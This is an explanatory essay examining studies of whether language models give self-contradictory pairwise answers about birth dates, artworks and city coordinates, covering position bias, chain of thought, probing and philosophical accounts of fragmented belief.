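If both methods used the same replies with coordinates, the 142 extra answers in the sorting calculation added 85 reversed edges on one axis and 98 on the other. Random answers would have added about 71 on each. The extra answers would then be no better than random, which might happen if the program had misread them or filled them in. Inability is an unlikely explanation, since the model scored 0% and 1% on cities whose coordinates it had to remember. The lower scores are probably closer to its ability, though they may overstate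 it by leaving out difficult questions.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also have the same scores for both cities and states, to the decimal place given, which could be a copying error. Their energy scores match for cities, at 0% and 1.05%, but for states they are 1.9% and 2.3% for V3 and 0.6% and 1.0% for R1. A repair experiment supports V3's entry in the main table, because it needed 6 true facts on one axis and 11 on the other, about as many as there were reversed edges. R1's entry may be wrong, but its energy scores are so close to V3's that an error would make no practical difference.

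The second method, which covers nine of the twelve models, rarely changes the results much for the other models. Both methods give upper bounds, so the lower score is the better estimate when they use the same replies. On the artworks, for example, this lowers o1-mini's score from 22% to 19%. On the states, GPT-4o's energy scores of 2.6% and 3.5% are higher than its sorting scores, so the main table already has the better estimates.

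Lin and colleagues have released their code and data. Anyone citing the Qwen3 scores, or DeepSeek-V3's scores on the invented map, should read the raw replies first.

### Scores after training on the facts

Lin and colleagues trained two small models on the objects' exact dates and coordinates using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added parameters. They then tested the models' knowledge of these facts and their answers to questions about pairs of objects. Each table entry gives the percentages before and after training.

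| Set | Llama-3-8B: facts known | Llama-3-8B: inconsistency | Qwen2-7B: facts known | Qwen2-7B: inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 15 → 80 | 16 → 15 | 0 → 10 | 17 → 40 |
| Ancient figures | 10 → 55 | 19 → 20 | 5 → 15 | 35 → 44 |
| Recent figures | 65 → 90 | 18.5 → 18 | 40 → 65 | 32 → 44 |
| Cities | 85 → 100 | 30 → 33 | 75 → 80 | 26 → 42 |
| States | 27 → 96 | 33 → 33 | 35 → 61 | 29 → 42 |

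The paper's conclusion that inconsistency generally rose holds mainly for Qwen2-7B, which learned little about the artworks and ancient figures. Llama-3-8B learned a great deal, but its consistency changed little. On the states, the share of facts it had learned rose from about a quarter to nearly all, while its score changed by only 0.2 points.

The starting scores don't match those in the main table. Llama-3-8B starts at 16% on the artworks but scored 24% in the main table, and Qwen2-7B starts at 35% on the ancient figures but scored 56%. The starting scores may be error rates. A model's error rate can't be less than half its true inconsistency score, and all ten starting scores are at least half the corresponding main-table scores. If they are error rates, the chance level is 50%, and training brought Qwen2-7B close to it.

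### How precise the scores are

Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so small differences between models mean little. If reversed edges occurred independently, a count of about 26 would typically vary by about five from run to run. GPT-4o's 26 and o4-mini's 28 on the ancient figures are therefore indistinguishable, but their 8 and 28 on the artworks probably reflect a real difference. The uncertainty is likely to be larger than this estimate, because one uncertain date can affect many comparisons.

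Each result also depends on one selection of objects. Another set of twenty medieval figures might be easier or harder, and repeating the questions about Wace and Hugh Primas wouldn't show that. The researchers would need to test several random sets drawn from the same list.

There is also no human baseline. Lin and colleagues write that these tasks may be trivial for human reasoning, but they tested no people. Their claim is probably true of the map with coordinates. But few people could order twenty medieval figures by birth date from memory, and someone answering 380 separate questions about them without notes would probably contradict themselves too. People would also make mistakes if they had to add up long chains of steps hundreds of times. Without data from people, readers can use the scores to compare models with each other and with chance, but not with human performance.

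### Newer models

Lin and colleagues submitted their paper on 23 June 2025. Nobody seems to have published a replication since then, or a count of cycles in newer models' answers about dates and places, so the scores describe only older models.

The closest later test of factual order uses lists instead of pairs. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to sort shuffled historical events or American presidents by date. They first checked that the model could give the correct year for each item and excluded any it got wrong, which separates ordering from recall. A list puts its items in a single order and so can't contain a cycle, which means their results measure errors rather than contradictions.

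GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, sorted every pair of twentieth-century events correctly in 20 trials, but only 45% of lists of five, 10% of lists of ten, and none of the lists of twenty or more. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman describe this as a steep drop in performance as the task becomes more complex, but most of the drop occurs because longer lists contain more pairs and so more chances for a mistake. Their average values of Kendall's τ imply that GPT-4.1 misordered about 6% of pairs whether the lists had five, ten or twenty events. The share rose to roughly 10% with 50 events and 17% with 100.

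GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted lists of up to 43 presidents without error. At minimal effort, GPT-5 got worse as lists grew longer, much as GPT-4.1 did. A model that can sort a whole list correctly would probably also answer pairwise questions consistently, but the presidents are an easy case because their order is famous. GPT-4.1 did better on all 43 than on a random 20. The result is therefore weak evidence of how consistently a model would order medieval poets whose dates it doesn't know.

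Unlike Lin and colleagues, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman measured the uncertainty in their scores. They ran 20 trials for each list length and repeated each prompt, because the same prompt occasionally produced a slightly different list even at temperature zero. The uncertainty was still large with 20 trials. GPT-4.1 sorted 36% of lists of ten presidents correctly, with a standard error of 11 points.

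Results from newer tests of compass directions and rewording are less reassuring. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 models on described scenarios and found that even the newer reasoning models couldn't reliably answer every question. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of logically related questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across the whole family only 60.3% of the time. At high reasoning effort, its consistency rose to 85.4%, while its accuracy fell to 96.0%. The most consistent of the seven configurations was o4-mini, at 96.9%, which also ranked among the most consistent models in Lin and colleagues' study. Almost no replies were unreadable, so parsing failures don't explain these results.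 But staying consistent when a question is reworded is a different property from giving many answers that fit into one order.

Researchers have found cycles in newer models' answers to questions of judgement. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged which of two long answers was better, 4.7% of the triads were circular for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random choices would make 25% circular on average. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), only one of Llama 4's eight sets of answers to the four most severe groups of moral dilemmas fitted a single ranking of principles.

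The order of the names also influences some newer models. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two first names they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time, so it must have done so in both orders for at least 64% of pairs. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash chose the first-listed name 51% of the time, which is close to no bias on average. Since neither name is correct, letting position decide is a harmless way to break a tie. Doing the same when comparing birth dates would produce two-way contradictions, but Blumer and colleagues did not test factual comparisons.

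## Where the contradictions come from

Lin and colleagues read some of the models' replies and found four kinds of mistake that led to contradictions. A model may date the same event differently in different replies. It may favour the answer "before" over "after". It may discuss the two objects in the opposite order from the question and then fail to reverse the relation. It may compare negative numbers wrongly, which Lin and colleagues give as the reason for the higher scores on the east-west axis. They don't say how common each mistake is. Some of these mistakes can produce a cycle only if the model makes them inconsistently.

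### Which mistakes can form a cycle

A model that gives each object a fixed number and always answers by comparing those numbers never contradicts itself, apart from ties, because numbers have an order. This is true even if the numbers are wrong dates or have nothing to do with dates. A model that always placed the more famous person first, or went by alphabetical order, would make many errors but produce no cycles. A cycle therefore shows that something other than a fixed value for each object affected at least one answer. The cause could be the order of the names, chance, or the particular pair in the question.

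Position bias produces two-way contradictions. Suppose twenty people were born at ten-year intervals, and a model answers "before" unless the first-named person was born more than fifteen years after the second. It gets every pair right except the 19 pairs of neighbours, for which it answers "before" whichever person is named first. That gives an inconsistency score of 19/190, or 10%, and an error rate of 5%. Removing the 19 wrong arrows leaves the correct order, so the bias creates no further contradictions.

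Forgetting to reverse the relation can have the same effect. Suppose Anna is older than Boris, and the question is whether Boris was born before or after Anna. The model discusses Anna first, correctly concludes that she was born before Boris, and gives "before" as its final answer, which means that Boris was born before Anna. A model that always discussed the older person first and always made this mistake would answer "before" to every question. Two of the causes that Lin and colleagues list may therefore sometimes be the same. If the model forgets only occasionally, the mistake acts like a random error and can also create longer cycles.

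Birth dates that vary between replies can cause both kinds of contradiction. When comparing Anna with Boris, a model might recall 1110 for Anna and 1120 for Boris. It might then recall 1115 for Boris and 1125 for Clara when comparing those two, and 1105 for Clara and 1115 for Anna in the last comparison. Each answer is correct for the dates recalled in that reply, but together the answers put Anna before Boris, Boris before Clara, and Clara before Anna. Such contradictions occur mostly between people born close together. If each recalled date varies independently with a standard deviation of ten years, the model misorders two people born ten years apart about 24% of the time, but two people born fifty years apart only about once in 5,000 questions.

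A model can also form a cycle without randomness or position bias if it uses different rules for different pairs. Suppose it compares birth years when it has both, and otherwise picks the more famous person as the one born later. It has birth years for Anna (1110) and Boris (1120) but not for Clara. Anna is the most famous of the three and Boris the least. The model then answers that Boris was born after Anna, Anna after Clara, and Clara after Boris.

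- Anna and Boris: the dates put Anna first.
- Boris and Clara: Clara is more famous, so Boris comes first.
- Clara and Anna: Anna is more famous, so Clara comes first.

These answers form a circular triad. Swapping the names or repeating the questions would not reveal the problem, because the answers would stay the same.

| Cause | Two-way contradictions | Longer cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date that never changes | No | No |
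| Choosing by fame or alphabetical order | No | No |
| Choosing by position | Yes | Only ones that use a two-way contradiction |
| Sometimes forgetting to reverse the relation | Yes | Yes |
| Dates that vary between replies | Yes | Yes |
| Different rules for different pairs | Not necessarily | Yes |

### Negative longitudes

Longitudes in the United States are negative when measured in degrees east, so a place at −82° lies east of one at −91°. A model that ignores the minus signs would reverse the two, because 91 is larger than 82. If it always ignored the signs, it would reverse the whole east-west order without contradicting itself, so this can't explain Llama-3-8B's score of 82% for cities. Ignoring the signs about half the time would produce that score, because the answers would then be no better than coin flips.

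The invented map can test this explanation. American latitudes are all positive, but both coordinates on the invented map run from −10 to 9, so minus signs should cause equal trouble on both axes. For cities, the five small models outside the Qwen3 family score between 14 and 66 points higher on the east-west axis. When the prompt gives the invented map's coordinates, four of them score within about 7 points on the two axes, which supports Lin and colleagues' explanation. Llama-3-8B is the exception, at 59% and 30%. It may also confuse east and west more often than north and south, but the scores alone can't show this.

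### Choices that contradict a model's own numbers

A model that can state the lengths of two rivers could use those lengths to decide which river is longer. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether models do this. They used ten attributes, which were the atomic number of elements, height of buildings, elevation of mountains, length of rivers, population of cities, population of countries, heat of chilli peppers, capacity of stadiums, number of students at universities, and number of social media followers people have. The ten models came from the Llama3, OLMo2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and ranged from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

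The models' stated numbers put pairs in the right order more often than their direct choices did. Keeping only the stated number closest to the truth makes the stated numbers look somewhat more accurate than they were. But this rule applied to all the models, so it doesn't easily explain why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B stated more accurate numbers than some much larger models yet compared the objects less accurately. A lack of facts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these two models' poor choices.

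Lehmann and colleagues then measured four influences on the choices:

- the order of the names in the question
- popularity, based on page views
- word association, meaning how close an object's name is to words such as "longest" rather than "shortest" in a standard map of word meanings
- whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order

These influences often overlap, as with Mount Everest, which is both famous and high. The more popular object was also the larger one for 68% of pairs of countries, but for only 24% of pairs of elements, because the familiar elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, are light. To separate the influences, the researchers selected equal numbers of questions for each of the sixteen combinations of the four influences. They then divided the model's accuracy when an influence favoured the right answer by its accuracy when the influence favoured the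 wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means the influence had no effect.

| Influence | Ratio | Could it cause contradictions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the names | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B; the strongest surface cue for every model | Yes |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | No |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 | No |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 for the largest models | Only if the numbers vary |

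If accuracy averaged 50%, a ratio of 2 would mean the model was right 67% of the time when the correct name was in its favoured position and 33% of the time otherwise. It would then choose the favoured position 67% of the time, so at least a third of its pairs would contain a two-way contradiction. The order of the names influenced most of the small and medium-sized models more than their own numbers did.

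Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing these ratios between models, because each ratio depends on how accurate the model is without the influence. They still use the ratios to argue that larger models rely more on their numbers. A second analysis, which tried to predict each choice from popularity, word association and position alone, supports this claim better. These cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did, but for larger models the numbers predicted better. The cues had an advantage, because the researchers fitted the cues' weights to each model's choices and did not fit the numbers. Even so, the cues predicted only 59% to 70% of choices on average, depending on the model.

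When the cues and the numbers favoured the same object, the researchers swapped the names to see which had determined the choice. For almost every model, the choice stayed the same in about 30% of these cases, although the cues now favoured the other object. Small and medium-sized models often switched to the object in the favoured position.

The largest models tended to follow their numbers when the two numbers were far apart and varied little with the wording of the question, and to follow the cues when the numbers were close or unstable. Lehmann and colleagues regard this as a sensible strategy, and it may well improve accuracy, but it can also create cycles. Suppose a model gives three rivers, X, Y and Z, lengths of 300, 380 and 460 kilometres, and uses these numbers only when they differ by more than 100. It picks Z as longer than X. The other two pairs are too close, so it follows a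 cue such as fame. If X is the most famous river and Z the least, it picks X as longer than Y and Y as longer than Z, which completes a circular triad. Lehmann and colleagues chose too few pairs to count such cycles, so how often they occur is unknown.

They also found that a model's numbers can change with the wording of the question, especially for small models, even though they always took the model's most probable reply. Lin and colleagues word their questions the same way, but compare each object with a different one each time. A model might therefore use one date for Wace when comparing him with Hugh Primas and another when comparing him with someone else. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

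### How models learn to compare

A study of models during training suggests how these habits arise. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Most of the text was ordinary writing, but they added sentences that correctly compared two countries by area, in varying amounts. At regular intervals, they checked whether each country's frequency in the text so far, its position in the question, or its true area best predicted the model's choices.

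When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases. They first favoured the country that had appeared more often, then favoured a position in the question, and finally began to choose by area. With 0.01% or none, they never got beyond choosing by position. With 1%, they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing by area.

Choosing the more frequent country is a reasonable first guess, because large countries tend to appear more often in text. The researchers also selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. When models were trained on this text, the frequency phase was much weaker and they learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that the data caused the habit, although selecting the text this way also changed its topics.

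Chan and colleagues found the same sequence in saved versions of the OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public and contains no added comparison sentences. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-parameter model began to do so after about a trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. All four have the same general design, so whether a model learns the comparison seems to depend partly on its size.

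These phases should affect consistency and accuracy differently. A model that always chooses the more frequent country is ranking countries by frequency, so its answers can be wrong but can't contradict each other. When position determines the answer instead, two-way contradictions become common. Chan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and published the results for five combinations of task and training stage. Position had a strong effect in four of the five, so those four show how bad the problem can get, not how common it is.

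| OLMo-2 32B: task and tokens seen | Choice changes with the order | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years, 84 billion | 72.6% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| Film box office, 1 trillion | 42.6% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| University founding years, 1 trillion | 35.0% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| University student numbers, 5 trillion | 37.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Country areas, 5 trillion | 12.8% | 78.1% | 9.1% |

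In the birth-year test, the model almost always chose the second-named person when the order affected its choice. The two-way contradictions alone would give an inconsistency score of 73%.

More training can therefore make a model temporarily less consistent and less accurate. OLMo-2 7B compared countries correctly 68% of the time after 17 billion tokens, 46% after 101 billion, and 65% at the end of training. Lehmann and colleagues found that a later version of this model, trained to follow instructions, was especially prone to position bias, so the bias seems to persist through the later training.

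Chan and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions and that answered immediately. Lin and colleagues tested fully trained models that reasoned in writing before answering, which might remove much of the bias.

### Does chain of thought help?

The evidence on chain of thought seems to conflict. Lehmann and colleagues found that it made Qwen3 models' choices agree more often with their own numbers, but Liu and colleagues found that it made models' answers more likely to form cycles.

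In the Qwen3 test, each model could write before answering, up to 1,024 tokens including the answer. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the model's own numbers rose by almost as much. The effects of name order, popularity and word association became negligible for the two larger models, but name order still had a large effect on the smallest.

Agreement remained well short of 100%, partly because the reasoning often used different numbers from those the model gave when asked directly. For example, Qwen3-32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it used 1,482 and about 1,547 metres instead, and chose Mount Davis. This was correct (the true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres) but contradicted its earlier numbers. In other replies, the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to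 justify the choice. The written reasoning is therefore not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

Liu and colleagues compared immediate answers with chain of thought for ten models on three tasks. Chain of thought lowered the share of five-object subsets without a cycle in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. For Llama-2-7B on the order of events in a story, the share fell from 88% to 41%.

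They suggest that a model may apply different standards in different replies when it writes out its reasoning. This is plausible for their two more subjective tasks, judging the coherence of summaries and the relevance of documents. But if subjectivity were the main cause, consistency should have fallen least on the order of events, the less subjective task. For the three models that were most consistent on document relevance with chain of thought, DeepSeek-V2, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-medium, the share without a cycle fell by 0 to 5 points on that task but by about 12 points on the order of events. The wording of the order question may have contributed, since it asked whether one event came "temporally or causally later", which allows two standards.

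Another possibility is that the immediate answers looked more consistent than they were, because the cycle test uses only one order of the objects and so misses fixed default answers. On questions about the order of events, Llama-2-7B's swapped-order score was close to chance both without chain of thought (56%) and with it (57%), but the share of subsets without a cycle halved with chain of thought. We would expect this if chain of thought replaced a fixed default with more varied guesses.

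Random sampling may have added to the variation. When the model answered immediately, Liu and colleagues could compare the probabilities of the two options, which involves no randomness. A chain of thought has to be generated token by token, and any randomness along the way can change the answer. The researchers sampled several chains of thought at a temperature of 0.7 to test how stable the answers were.

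Differences between the models probably matter too. Qwen3's developers had trained it specifically to reason in writing, whereas Liu and colleagues tested older, mostly small models. On questions about the order of events, chain of thought also lowered all ten of those models' agreement with human annotations, so it was making their answers worse in general, while it made Qwen3's answers more accurate.

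The two studies also measured different things. Checking whether a model's choice between two rivers matches the lengths it states doesn't show whether its choices about many rivers form a cycle. Neither study compared the number of cycles in a reasoning model's answers about simple facts with and without chain of thought. Lin and colleagues always asked for written reasoning, so their results can't show its effect. However, GPT-4o made no contradictions about the cities, so a model can write out its reasoning and be completely consistent.

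### Why learning the facts may not help

Contradictions don't seem to come mainly from missing facts. Lin and colleagues trained two small models on dates and coordinates. The training increased both models' factual knowledge, but Qwen2-7B became less consistent and Llama-3-8B's consistency barely changed.

The starting scores in this experiment don't match the main table, but Llama-3-8B's results for the cities make sense as error rates. Its east-west answers in the main table were at the level of coin flips, which would give an error rate of about 50%. Its north-south score of 25.5% implies an error rate of at least about 13%, if that score is close to the true minimum. These two rates average about 31%, close to the reported starting score of 30%.

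On this reading, Llama-3-8B's main problem with places was comparing longitudes, which learning more coordinates wouldn't fix. Before training, it could correctly date only 15% of the artworks but would have answered 84% of the comparisons between them correctly, perhaps because an approximate date was often enough. After training, it could correctly date 80% of them but did hardly any better on the comparisons, so it probably made little use of the dates it had learned. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that the models often failed to apply what they had learned to questions about relations.

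Qwen2-7B seems to have lost some of its ability to compare. Its score for the cities rose from 26% to 42%. If its east-west answers were at chance both before and after training, its north-south error rate must have risen from almost zero to about 34%. Training on isolated facts may have disrupted the written reasoning that the comparison questions require. Testing the models on comparisons with all the numbers in the prompt, before and after training, would help show whether this happened.

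### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Lin and colleagues suggest that the contradictions have a deeper cause in how language models learn, which is by predicting the next token from the ones before it. They argue that this builds connections in one direction only, "lacking the necessary backward edges to enforce consistency", and that full self-consistency may be inherently difficult for current models. They base this argument on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the relations between them, and don't test it experimentally.

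The "reversal curse", a known weakness of language models, makes it more plausible. Lehmann and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". A model that learned "Wace was born before Hugh Primas" only as a sentence might similarly fail when asked about Hugh Primas first. But a model can answer without having learned any such sentence, by recalling a date for each name and comparing the two, which doesn't require it to reverse anything.

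The scores also count against a strong version of the claim. GPT-4o had no reversed edges for the cities on either axis, and neither did o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1 on the invented map when the prompt gave the coordinates, although all three generate their answers token by token. GPT-4o did contradict itself about the ancient figures, but its architecture was the same for both sets, so the difference must come from the questions, most likely from how well it could recall the facts.

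These models have also had other kinds of training, so their success doesn't show what next-token prediction can achieve alone. The saved versions of OLMo-2 32B are better evidence. At the end of its main training on ordinary text, the model gave the same answer in both orders for 87% of country pairs, and most of those answers were right. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues withheld a fifth of the country pairs from the comparison sentences used to train a small model. The model learned to choose by area about as well on the withheld pairs as on the pairs it had seen, so it had not merely memorised sentences.

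A weaker version of the claim remains plausible. Next-token prediction trains a model to predict each piece of text, but never directly compares its answers to separate questions. A model may become consistent by learning stable facts and a reliable way to compare them, but this kind of training doesn't guarantee that it will.

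## What the scores show about a model's beliefs

An inconsistency score, low or high, does not by itself show whether a model has coherent beliefs about when people were born or where cities lie.

### Low scores without true or stable beliefs

A program that sorts names alphabetically scores 0%, and so does a model that always uses the same wrong dates. Repeating the questions would not expose either, because both would give the same answers again.

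Language models do repeat their mistakes in this way. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer they drew 15 more replies with some randomness, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between replies became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Repeating a question to see whether the answer changes therefore misses a larger share of errors in larger models.

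Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting errors without an answer key, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that measures how much the replies differ in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since 15 identical wrong answers vary no more than 15 identical right ones. The results are more informative for probes, which are small programs trained to read a model's internal activity. Even when the training and test questions came from the same collection, probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The models' internal activity therefore carries some sign of self-consistent errors, but a weaker one than for errors that vary.

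A second model can help reveal consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing how two models order the same medieval poets might therefore reveal wrong dates that neither model's score can show.

Answers can also be consistent with each other when there is no fixed belief behind them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a guessing game. One model received ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions from another model. After each answer, the researchers asked the first model which item it had chosen, but they did so in a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence later answers in the game.

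GPT-4o changed its target at least once in every game. The target changed in 43% of turns when it was a number and in 23% when it was a named thing, even though the temperature was zero. Yet a language model used as an automatic checker found no contradictions among GPT-4o's answers to the other player. Someone who saw only those answers would have assumed that GPT-4o had one target in mind throughout.

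Luo and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep an unstated goal. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o never chose a target. Nothing in the conversation recorded a choice, so each time the researchers asked, the model could produce a new target that fitted its answers so far. The target did not drift when the conversation stated it. The game is therefore weak evidence about birth dates, which a model can learn in training and store in its parameters. The "probe" in the paper's title is a question put to the model, so the results don't directly show what its internal activity contained.

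### Information that a model does not use

A high score doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant facts. After Llama-3-8B learned the artworks' dates, for example, it could state most of them correctly but compared the artworks hardly any better than before.

Probes give more general evidence that models hold such information. Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activity inside Llama-2 models at the last token of each place's or person's name. They fitted a linear formula to predict the place's coordinates or the person's date of death from that activity, then tested it on names they had left out of the fitting. R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was high, and this result became well-known evidence that language models represent space and time.

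A name's spelling can reveal part of the answer, however. Many places whose names begin with "San" or "Santa" are in California, for instance, so a formula could roughly predict a place's location from the letters alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for places in the world and in the United States. The probes still explain 63–77% of the variance that spelling doesn't. As an invented example, if spelling alone gave an R² of 0.5 and the probe reached 0.85, the probe would have explained 0.35 of the remaining 0.5, or 70%.

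Most of that remainder therefore reflects something beyond the names, and the original conclusion still holds for countries and continents. It doesn't hold for New York City, where the R² for Llama-2-7B was only 0.22 and the scores could reflect either a map of the city or clues in the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's results already suggested this, because probes fitted without one borough located places in that borough only slightly better than chance.

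Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers train the probe separately, so it can extract something the model never uses. To find out what a model uses, they have to change its internal activity and see whether its answers change. Qin and colleagues did this with short prompts about family ties, ages and other relations.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model two prompts. In the first, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. In the second, Beth is the mother of both Alice and Carol. The researchers replaced the model's activity for the last part of the first prompt, which introduces Carol, with its activity for the matching part of the second. If the model had computed Carol's place in the whole family as it processed the prompt, it should then have identified her as Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol,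 it should still have identified her as Alice's granddaughter.

She usually remained the granddaughter, with the clearest exceptions in the family-tree prompts. The models seem to have stored mostly separate links and combined them only when a question required it. Such links can contain a cycle because, unlike positions on a line, they don't have to form an order.

Qin and colleagues then edited a few of the stored links. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, so its answers fitted no single family tree. A relation and its reverse can therefore depend on different pieces of stored information, which is one way a two-way contradiction could arise. But the researchers had to create this conflict, and the relations came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how a model stores birth dates it learned in training.

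### Telling noise from conflicting beliefs

Lin and colleagues ask each question in a separate conversation, so a cycle among the answers has at least three possible explanations. The answers the model gives most often may fit an order, but chance may have changed one of them. The answers may depend on context, such as the wording or the order of the names. Or the model may hold three conflicting beliefs and express them reliably whenever asked.

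Suppose a model favours the right answer for each pair among Anna, Boris and Clara but gives it only 90% of the time. Its three answers will form a circular triad in 9% of runs. Asking each question many times would show that the cycle is only noise. Rewording the questions and swapping the names would show whether the answers depend on context.

| Test | If the cause is noise | If the cause is context | If the beliefs conflict |
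|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Answers vary | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Swap the names or reword the question | Answers vary no more than before | Answers change in a regular way | Answers stay the same |
| Take the majority answer for each pair, one wording at a time | Usually no cycle | Cycle with some wordings only | Cycle with every wording |

The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the model gives its more common answer. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, the majority of eleven replies will favour the other answer only about 0.03% of the time. At 60%, this happens about a quarter of the time. Setting the temperature to zero hides how close the model was to answering differently, so it doesn't solve this problem.

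A full test of one triad, with three pairs, two name orders, four wordings and eleven repetitions, takes 264 questions. That is fewer than the 380 needed to build a graph of twenty objects, so researchers could test a few of the cycles they find. They should use new answers, because the original ones were selected for forming a cycle and including them would make the conflict look more stable than it is.

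A cycle that persists through all these tests could still come from a model that compares dates for some pairs and fame for others. To rule that out, the researcher would also have to ask the model for the dates. If the model reliably gives three different years and still answers in a cycle, it has the information to resolve the conflict but doesn't use it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs help predict a model's responses. They used three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting the result of a social science experiment. Each task had 500 cases, and they asked for 16 responses to each case, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of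 the responses and used it to predict the others.

The predictions ordered responses correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but much less often for weaker ones. Some weaker models seemed to have a usable degree of belief but to apply it inconsistently in bets and decisions. For instance, a model might give an event a 60% chance but refuse a bet that makes sense at those odds. So contradictory responses can come from a single belief that the model expresses badly.

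The method tests one yes-or-no question at a time. It can distinguish stable beliefs from noise, but a researcher would have to check separately whether those beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, if applied to birth dates, it might find that a model stably believes Anna was born before Boris, Boris before Clara, and Clara before Anna, which is a cycle.

Smolin and Wilder also argue that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running conversation from those of the underlying model. They let a model reason for a while, continued from that point several times independently, and compared the beliefs they inferred. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. In Lin and colleagues' test, every answer follows its own chain of thought. On this view, a cycle may be more like a disagreement among three people who had the same education than like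 one person contradicting themselves.

### Beliefs in fragments

People can hold beliefs that contradict each other without noticing. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to hold three beliefs that could not all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

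Lewis denied ever believing the impossible combination. He described his beliefs as broken into overlapping fragments, each internally consistent, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel, but no fragment contained all three. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

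In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) defends this kind of account with cases in which information guides someone's behaviour for some purposes but isn't available for others. Llama-3-8B fits this description, since it could state the artworks' dates but apparently not compare them. Egan acknowledges that it is still unclear how to model fragmented belief or judge whether a fragmented believer is rational.

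Fragments explain a model's contradictions only if we can predict which fragment will guide which answer. If we assign a new fragment to every prompt, the explanation fits any set of answers, including random ones. A useful version would predict, for example, that a model uses one date for Wace whenever the question mentions another poet and a different date whenever it mentions a king. Lin and colleagues' published scores can't test such a prediction, but repeatedly asking about carefully chosen pairs could.

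Psychologists have found similar conflicts in people's knowledge of their own surroundings. Moar and Bower (1983), in *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge*, asked people familiar with Cambridge in England to estimate from memory the angles at which streets meet. The streets formed triangles, so the three angles in each should have added up to 180°. The estimates were biased towards right angles and added up to more than 180°. For example, if someone remembered three 60° angles as 70° each, the total would be 210°, which is impossible for a triangle on a flat map.

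We don't usually conclude from such errors that people have no beliefs about their streets. They may store each junction separately, or have a coherent map and distort it when they estimate an angle. Either could also be true of a language model. But the experiment doesn't provide the human baseline that Lin and colleagues' scores lack, because an angle estimate can be slightly off, while an answer of "before" or "after" is either right or wrong.

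### Does belief require coherence?

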